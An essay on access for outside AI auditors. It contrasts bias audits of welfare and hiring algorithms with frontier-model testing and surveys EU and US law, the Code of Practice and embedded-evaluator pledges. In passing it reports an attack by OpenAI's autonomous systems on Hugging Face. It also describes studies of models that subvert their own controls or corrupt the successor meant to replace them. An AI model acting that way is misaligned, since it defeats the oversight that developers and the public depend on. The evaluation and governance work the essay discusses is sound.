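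Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases before using the model, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. That seems right for language, an obvious stand-in for ethnicity, but less convincing for sex. The model used 500 decision trees, in which the same answer can lead to different further questions, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. Someone had to run the model to find that, all else equal, it flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

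### Amsterdam's live pilot reversed the bias

Amsterdam supplied the kind of evidence that Rotterdam had withheld. The city was developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It wanted the model to flag fewer people than its caseworkers did while finding more applications with real problems. The model used 15 characteristics and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

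The city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. It also ran the journalists' tests on real cases and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that these totals covered the model's right and wrong answers for different groups. They made it possible to calculate several measures of fairness for the original model:

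| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. In Rotterdam, the journalists could calculate only the first measure. Amsterdam chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The city would still have had to choose a measure if it had more access, because when groups differ in how often they need investigating, improving a model on one measure generally makes it worse on another.

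The first tests used applications from 2021 and 2022 that experts had reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the tests showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then changed the weights given to past cases in training, and the gap by nationality largely disappeared.

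Amsterdam tried the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The original model had wrongly flagged men more often. The corrected model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying whom to investigate. The city ended the pilot that November.

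This reversal was visible only in the pilot's results, combined with each applicant's sex and nationality. The model used neither characteristic, and its design was unusually easy to understand. A careful reader of the documents might have predicted that it would flag too many people, because more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. But this comparison would not have shown which groups the extra mistakes would affect. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain than the excess flags.

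Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would give a *z* of about 1.8, just below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he thought the team needed about 12 more months of testing.

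The case does not show that outcome data is always a better guide than development tests. Those tests also used real applications and expert judgements, yet they did not predict what happened with the next group of applicants, so an auditor would have to keep collecting results for as long as the city used the model. The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still gives the pre-pilot prediction that it would treat most groups more equally than current practice.

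Outcome data also reveals problems only for the groups that someone checks. The journalists found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked. Correcting the training data for nationality had widened this gap. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to trust the city's totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce its own earlier analysis, although the results were substantively the same.

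### When to wait for evidence of injury

Harms auditors can argue that their work should come first because people have already suffered. Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. Some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Nobody needs to predict these harms, and more people may suffer them while auditors study something else.

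A forecast of a future catastrophe assumes that the model has the dangerous ability, that someone will get around its safeguards, that this person will want to cause harm, and that the attempt will succeed. If each of these four assumptions independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 24%. Auditors who start from an actual injury don't need these assumptions, and may discover a kind of harm that nobody thought to predict.

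An injury is direct evidence that someone was hurt, but its cause may remain uncertain. Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the algorithm's role in the childcare scandal is still unclear. Victims may not know that a model was involved. Government-backed auditors found that people in Rotterdam could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Frontier testers have the better argument when even one failure would be unacceptable. Amsterdam could stop its pilot after 1,600 applications, but if a model helped someone start a pandemic, auditors would have no outcome to examine until the disaster had happened. Diakopoulos similarly writes that tests before release are particularly necessary for some high-risk or rare scenarios, while audits after release can examine what a system did.

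How much priority this justifies depends heavily on the probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. At 1 in 10 million, it amounts to one. A decade without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case, so past outcomes can't show which estimate is closer. Tests of the model's abilities and safeguards can at least narrow the range.

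The people a harms auditor wants to protect may also object to waiting for injuries. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called on the city to drop Smart Check. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city ran the pilot anyway and learned about the new biases from investigations of real applicants.

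## What laws and agreements oblige companies to open

Journalists can ask a city such as Rotterdam for records under freedom of information laws, but those laws rarely cover private companies. An auditor who wants a company's data or models needs another legal right or the company's consent. Harms auditors have a few such rights, mainly against large platforms in Europe and through lawsuits in the US. The European Commission has the clearest right to examine a frontier model, while independent testers still depend almost entirely on companies' consent.

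### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the service. "Vetted" researchers can also request internal data. Platforms must comply, or the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

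To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A newsroom like Lighthouse Reports would probably not qualify on its own. The research must also concern the systemic risks listed in the Act, or how well the platform reduces them. These risks include harm to mental well-being, to minors and to the right to non-discrimination.

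A university researcher might suspect, for example, that LinkedIn, a designated platform, shows well-paid jobs to men more often than to women. The researcher would apply through a Commission portal for data on who saw which posts. The regulator in Ireland, where LinkedIn has its EU base, would then have up to 80 working days to decide. If it approved the application, it would send LinkedIn a formal request specifying the data and how to provide it, perhaps in a secure environment that prevents copying. LinkedIn would have 15 days to ask for changes if it did not have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

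This procedure comes from a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025 and that took effect on 29 October. According to the Commission, researchers can request data such as what individual users saw, the information a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. This is close to what harms auditors want, but it covers only data from the platform, so a researcher could study who saw a job advertisement but not whom the employer later rejected.

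Eighty working days are 16 weeks, so even someone who applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026 for a decision. The right to public data is older, and experience with it has not been encouraging. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok used burdensome procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. These disputes were over data that ordinary users could already see. Platforms have stronger reasons to withhold internal records, although they may find it harder to refuse requests that the regulator has already approved.

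Whether Article 40 applies to a chatbot depends on where the chatbot runs. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok's features on X, treating a chatbot built into a designated platform as part of that platform. A separate chatbot needs its own designation. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But if the Commission designated the search feature, it would still be unclear whether researchers could request conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web. Those conversations probably include many about illness and distress.

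### What a lawsuit can uncover

The US has no general equivalent of Article 40, but people who sue a company can demand evidence from it. Federal court rules entitle each side to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case, unless it is legally privileged. A harms auditor can then analyse the material as an expert witness.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how this might work for hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He had no data on other applicants, so he had to make a plausible case from his own experience. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that software had made the decision.

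In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main discrimination claims against Workday proceed, accepting that the company could be liable as an agent of employers that had handed part of their hiring decisions to its tools. The ruling matters for auditors because a vendor may hold records from thousands of employers, while a case against one employer would usually cover only that employer's applicants.

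In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other people aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants assessed by HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features. Outsiders rarely get such a list, and New York's hiring law does not entitle them to one.

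These rulings did not decide whether the tools discriminate. The people who join the case are older applicants who did not get a recommendation, so an expert could not calculate a selection rate from their records alone. The expert would also need records, with ages, for younger applicants and everyone the tools recommended. Many application forms do not ask for a date of birth, so the expert might have to estimate ages from graduation years. Errors in those estimates could hide or exaggerate a gap, as errors in inferred race did.

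Lawsuits are slow, too. Mobley waited more than two years for preliminary approval of a collective case. A judge can order both sides to keep the evidence confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees any analysis. But applicants can still sue for themselves even if the EEOC stops bringing disparate impact cases.

### The European Commission's right to examine a model

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Its AI Office can do this to check whether a company is complying with the Act when the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools,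 including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, but the quoted wording seems broad enough to include them.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Before then, it had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, almost two months after the model's launch. In a similar case, the Commission could now make a formal request.

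Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model using its powers, but independent testers have no right to demand access on their own initiative. Otherwise, testers in Europe have to rely on the Act's requirement that companies evaluate their own models if those models pose systemic risks. Most large developers have chosen to meet this duty by following the Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

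### Twenty business days under the Code of Practice

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter, people who evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, which can include activations, gradients, token probabilities and versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They should also have information about the model and its training data, enough computing power and enough time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most systemic risks. Under Appendix 3.5, companies should also have qualified independent evaluators test the model and give them the same access and resources.

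This is the closest frontier testers have to a legal standard for access, but it leaves companies much discretion. A company initially decides what access is "appropriate" for a given test. It can skip outside testing if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment. It can also go without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find a qualified one. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

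Anthropic signed the Code, and METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half of the Code's 20-day benchmark. That alone does not prove a breach, since another evaluator may have had longer or one of the exceptions may have applied. The AI Office could ask Anthropic to explain, but the Code gives METR no right to the other 10 days.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to disclose information. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally.

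The report on each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. SB 53 can still make a promise of access enforceable if a large developer puts it in its published framework, because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. For example, if the framework promised testers 20 business days with a helpful-only model, cutting that to five could break the law. This penalty would not apply to a promise that the chief executive made only on social media.

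New York's RAISE Act was amended to resemble California's law more closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The Act does not give independent testers a right to access the models. Earlier drafts of both states' bills required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final votes.

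Illinois has gone further with SB 315, enacted in 2026, which requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also has rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff commented on the bill's wording, so it has an interest in presenting the law as a milestone. The law concerns catastrophic risk, so it would do little to help an auditor find out whether a hiring tool rejects more women.

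Two other states passed laws in 2026 about who may do the auditing:

- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license independent auditors. A licensing bill could follow in early 2027.
- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for such auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of them. The Transparency Coalition says that AB 1405 bars anyone who has not registered from offering or conducting an AI audit.

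The register could also affect harms auditors. Many of the people who exposed biased systems did not sell audits, and whether they would have to register depends on how the state defines an audit. Registration could make poor commercial audits less common, but a broad definition might discourage the outsiders who depend least on companies.

### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers and an executive order. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government up to 30 days with advanced models before release. Earlier drafts set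 the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final order also encourages early access for some operators of critical infrastructure.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the federal period is about as long as the Code's, but the two arrangements serve different people. Power companies or banks with early access could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, without assessing the model for anyone else.

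The framework that fills in the details was ready by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House planned to brief companies on the framework but would not say whether it would be published. Three days later Axios reported that it would stay secret. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the government uses or who its "trusted partners" are. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the framework.

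Cato accepts that some details could help attackers and should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. This seems right, especially since companies may be under more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. The government has used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and a company that has seen this happen to a competitor may be reluctant to refuse a voluntary test. Outsiders cannot tell how free that choice is while the framework is secret.

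### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on the most advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

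*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since committed to a 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor, forming an internal team to monitor model safety and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dates concerns what the companies must show them.

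A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm to read its policies, without giving anyone access to a model. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the problem is real, because two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

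The accord also lets the company choose its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness, since safety claims about AI rest on companies' own tests or on assessors they chose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### Pledges to let evaluators inside

Two weeks before the accord, AI executives had made a more ambitious promise. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and announced that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. News outlets had recently given heavy coverage to an attack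 by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September was an attempt to turn these promises into conditions. It links to statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's "highly privileged employees". Evaluators would have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and could speak candidly with employees one-to-one. The exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties applies to this demand.

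Under the other conditions, companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. They should use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, let them speak directly to the board, and not retaliate over unflattering results. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

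The signatories come from both sides of AI auditing. They include Joy Buolamwini, Miranda Bogen and Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation Humane Intelligence tests AI for social harms. Stephen Casper, who led the case for white-box access, also signed, along with Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which researches AI safety. The letter now has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. All signed in a personal capacity, so their employers have not necessarily endorsed the conditions. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, who could include harms auditors whom no company would invite in.

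### What Anthropic and OpenAI have provided

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first partner under the pledge. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's" and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a large commercial relationship with Anthropic could conflict with the letter's first condition.

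In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own priorities for safety assessments, which included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating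 whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training and internal use as well as tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to compare the terms with the letter:

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce gets in its six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models, including at least one internal model; raw chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
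| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions only to protect a short list of interests | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information |
| Public release of findings and evidence | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Direct communication with the board | The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

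Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can see the limits of the evidence.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds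 Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which calls for an auditor, but not Altman's pledge, which described what the auditor would see.

### The AEF-1 standard

When access depends on the developer's consent, readers need to know what the evaluator agreed to in return. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each report. Those who do must state, for example, whether the developer had organisational or financial control over them, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

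METR used the checklist for its report on four companies, and Transluce used AEF-1 for its study of chatbots and mental health. SecureBio follows it too, and adds that developers have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance. No law requires any of this, so a company can refuse the conditions, and the evaluator must then decide whether limited access is better than none.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard misses obvious conflicts of interest. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman takes this example from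 METR's own disclosures, but a less careful evaluator could have completed the same checklist without mentioning the talks. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The question about control has a similar gap. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that but would not bar it from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

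Longer time limits and a few more questions would close these gaps fairly easily. The evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has the same need for good relations that METR acknowledged. A checklist can reveal this pressure but not remove it. A vetted researcher under Article 40 or an expert appointed by the Commission depends less on the company's goodwill.

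### Which demands have a legal right behind them

| What auditors want | Legal right or consent? | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data from large platforms | Legal right in the EU, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Only designated services and systemic risks |
| Hiring decisions and applicants' details | Legal right in a US lawsuit | The parties and their experts | Slow; the evidence may stay confidential |
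| Summaries of hiring audits | Legal right under New York City's Local Law 144 | Anyone | Employers decide whether the law covers them |
| Conversations with a separate chatbot | Consent, unless the EU designates the service | Researchers whom the company chooses | The company controls the data |
| A frontier model, including source code | Legal right in the EU, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Independent testers cannot invoke it |
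| A helpful-only version, activations and 20 business days | Consent, through the EU's Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the company appoints | The company judges what is appropriate |
| A yearly audit of frontier developers | Legal duty in Illinois | An independent auditor | Concerns catastrophic risk |
| Models before their US release | Consent, through the federal framework | The government and some infrastructure operators | The terms are secret |
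| Employee-like access inside a company | Consent, through pledges and contracts | Evaluators whom the company accepts | The company can narrow or end it |

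## Why the two sets of demands can conflict

In principle, harms auditors and frontier testers could each get the access they want without taking anything from the other. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, treats their requests as parts of one policy in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). It wrote that access to inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher who suspects unlawful discrimination, but that assessing the malicious use of an advanced model may require much more. For the latter, NTIA quoted a proposal from ARC, where METR began, that auditors should be able to simulate what someone could do with stolen weights.

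CDT (2025) also drew on both sides of the field. In comments on a draft report for California, it argued for transparency about how companies train and deploy AI, citing Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box access.

The two sets of demands can conflict when one contract, access programme or law has to serve both groups of auditors, because terms that suit one group may exclude the other.

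### Customer data and the terms that exclude it

An outcome audit needs records about real people, labelled by race, sex or age and kept long enough to analyse. For example, NTIA says a test for discrimination in lending might require personal data about loan applicants. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write malware doesn't need such records, so an agreement drafted for frontier testing can exclude customers' data with little effect on the tester's work. The open letter on embedded evaluators makes such an exception.

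Suppose an embedded evaluator at a chatbot company hears that the chatbot gives women worse advice about chest pain. The evaluator can send it made-up questions from men and women, but can't find out how many women received the bad advice or what they did next without access to real conversations.

This conflict is one of principle, but it exists mostly within harms auditing and would arise even if frontier testing did not exist. Auditors want to keep the records of the people the audit is meant to protect, and many of those people would rather the company deleted what they wrote. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and people usually complain after 60, most of the evidence will be gone. Keeping everything for a year would preserve it, but would also expose every user to the risk of a leak.

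There seems to be no public case of a company refusing records to a harms auditor because of terms it had agreed with a frontier tester. The risk is that companies and legislators will copy those terms into agreements meant to cover every kind of harm.

### The security case for a few vetted testers

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model anywhere and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take the copy back. Each additional holder of the weights adds another chance of theft. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of losing a copy in a given year, then:

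chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5% for five holders and 87% for 200. NTIA concludes that companies need to vet researchers before giving them access to certain parts of a system, and then monitor and limit that access.

The same formula explains why harms research benefits from many people. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one language, and each outside researcher has a 2% chance of trying that language. Five researchers have about a 10% chance of finding the failure, and 200 have a 98% chance. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses in less widely used languages among the flaws outsiders have found in released models.

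Having more evaluators also brings in different kinds of knowledge. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury points out that the same product may need a very different evaluation if the company markets it to people under 18, to people with disabilities or in another region. An AI engineer may know little about any of these markets.

Much of the conflict disappears because the two calculations concern different kinds of access. Two hundred people can question a chatbot without holding its weights. A company creates a problem if it runs a single access programme and holds every applicant to the entry requirements for weights. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes, while applicants with fewer connections might never hear back. This evidence comes from informal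 discussions among researchers in 2024, so it is better evidence of what researchers believed than of how OpenAI treated applicants.

Some harms auditors need the model itself. In Rotterdam, the journalists had to run the city's welfare model on altered records to find out what raised people's scores. A rule that only vetted security specialists may hold model files would have stopped them. But a stolen copy of that model could at worst have helped some benefit recipients avoid an investigation, whereas a stolen frontier model might help someone attack a power grid. Restrictions on who may hold a model should therefore depend on what a thief could do with it. The security case for them is strong for frontier models but weak for most of the scoring systems that harms auditors examine.

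### Confidential access and public findings

A frontier tester's report may contain a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, which the company has good reason to keep secret. It may also contain trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. METR has accepted redactions in return for access.

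Harms auditors usually need to publish details that a company would like to remove. For example, a rejected applicant deciding whether to sue can use the finding that a named tool selected Black applicants at 70% of the white rate, but can do very little with a statement that an unnamed product showed "differences of potential concern".

Secret results can also affect people's legal position. The Cato Institute (2026) asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage if it had received government approval under the unpublished federal framework. If approval offered some protection, an injured person might have to challenge a test whose results no outsider could read.

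Harms researchers accept some delay. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose, a researcher reports a flaw promptly and then keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit before the company fixes it, but less sense for a biased hiring tool, which harms applicants whether or not the details are public. If the tool screens 10,000 applicants a week, it will screen almost 130,000 more before the public learns of the problem.

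A contract could require strict secrecy for attack methods but let auditors publish evidence of injury. But a company might object that this evidence also reveals trade secrets, such as how many people use a product. That leaves a disagreement of principle about whether the public's interest in a finding should outweigh the company's interest in secrecy.

Deep access does not explain all the secrecy. Some clients of New York's hiring auditors also kept their results private, and those audits needed no access to activations or weights. Stan's report and METR's redactions show that AI companies want control over what evaluators publish, but neither shows that a company has used an agreement with a frontier tester to suppress a finding about discrimination.

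### Before release at the developer, years later at the hospital

Frontier testers want to start earlier than they do now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also act against its developer while only staff are using it, before outside testers receive the final version. For example, it might try to corrupt the model that will replace it.

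Auditors who assess harms often have to wait for outcome data. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) write that short-term tests reveal little about how a system's effects differ between groups or what happens to people afterwards. They want evaluation to continue for as long as a system is in use, and argue that US law on government performance, evidence-based policy and procurement already gives public bodies the authority to require this.

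Small differences in outcomes can take a long time to detect. If a hiring tool really selects 20% of one group and 14% of another, an auditor needs about 300 applicants from each group to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. An employer with 25 applicants a month from each group would need a year to reach that number. The vendor may have replaced the model by then, in which case the data would describe the old one.

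Auditors make these requests to different organisations at different times, so the requests seldom compete directly. For example, a developer can open a model to testers in March, and a hospital that buys it in June can start keeping records, without either waiting for the other.

If the hospital's records later reveal a problem, the auditor may want to run the old model again to find the cause. But the hospital may have no right to the model, and the developer may have retired it. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers need continued access to a version that does not change. Frontier testers usually care more about the next model, so they have less reason to press developers to keep old ones available. Developers would have to spend money and use computing power to do so, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from testing new models.

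### What a safe harbour protects

Both groups have reason to want protection from the companies they test. In 2024, the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited many tests that outside researchers wanted to run, such as trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Researchers who ran them anyway risked losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced other people's pictures. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

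Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. It would waive claims under the main US anti-hacking law and under the copyright law against breaking digital locks. It could not be the sole judge of good faith.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore those it had suspended wrongly. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards.

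The promises would cover research into any kind of flaw, from discrimination to weapons advice. They would not protect researchers from criminal law. In some places, knowingly getting an image generator to produce illegal images can be a crime, even to test it.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting a safe harbour. Both sides of the field could easily share this demand, partly because it left out what each finds hardest to get. A safe harbour protects people who use the access they already have. Longpre and colleagues call the technical version a "precondition" for wider participation if companies decide to offer earlier or deeper access. They do not require companies to offer either.

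| Researcher's question | What the safe harbours would protect | What the researcher would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot rate job applicants differently when their names change? | Repeated questions about made-up applicants | An employer's real applicants, cut-offs and decisions |
| Does an image generator copy artists' work? | Prompts designed to bring out copies | The images used in training |
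| Could a chatbot help with a cyberattack? | Attempts to get past its safeguards | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning and activations |

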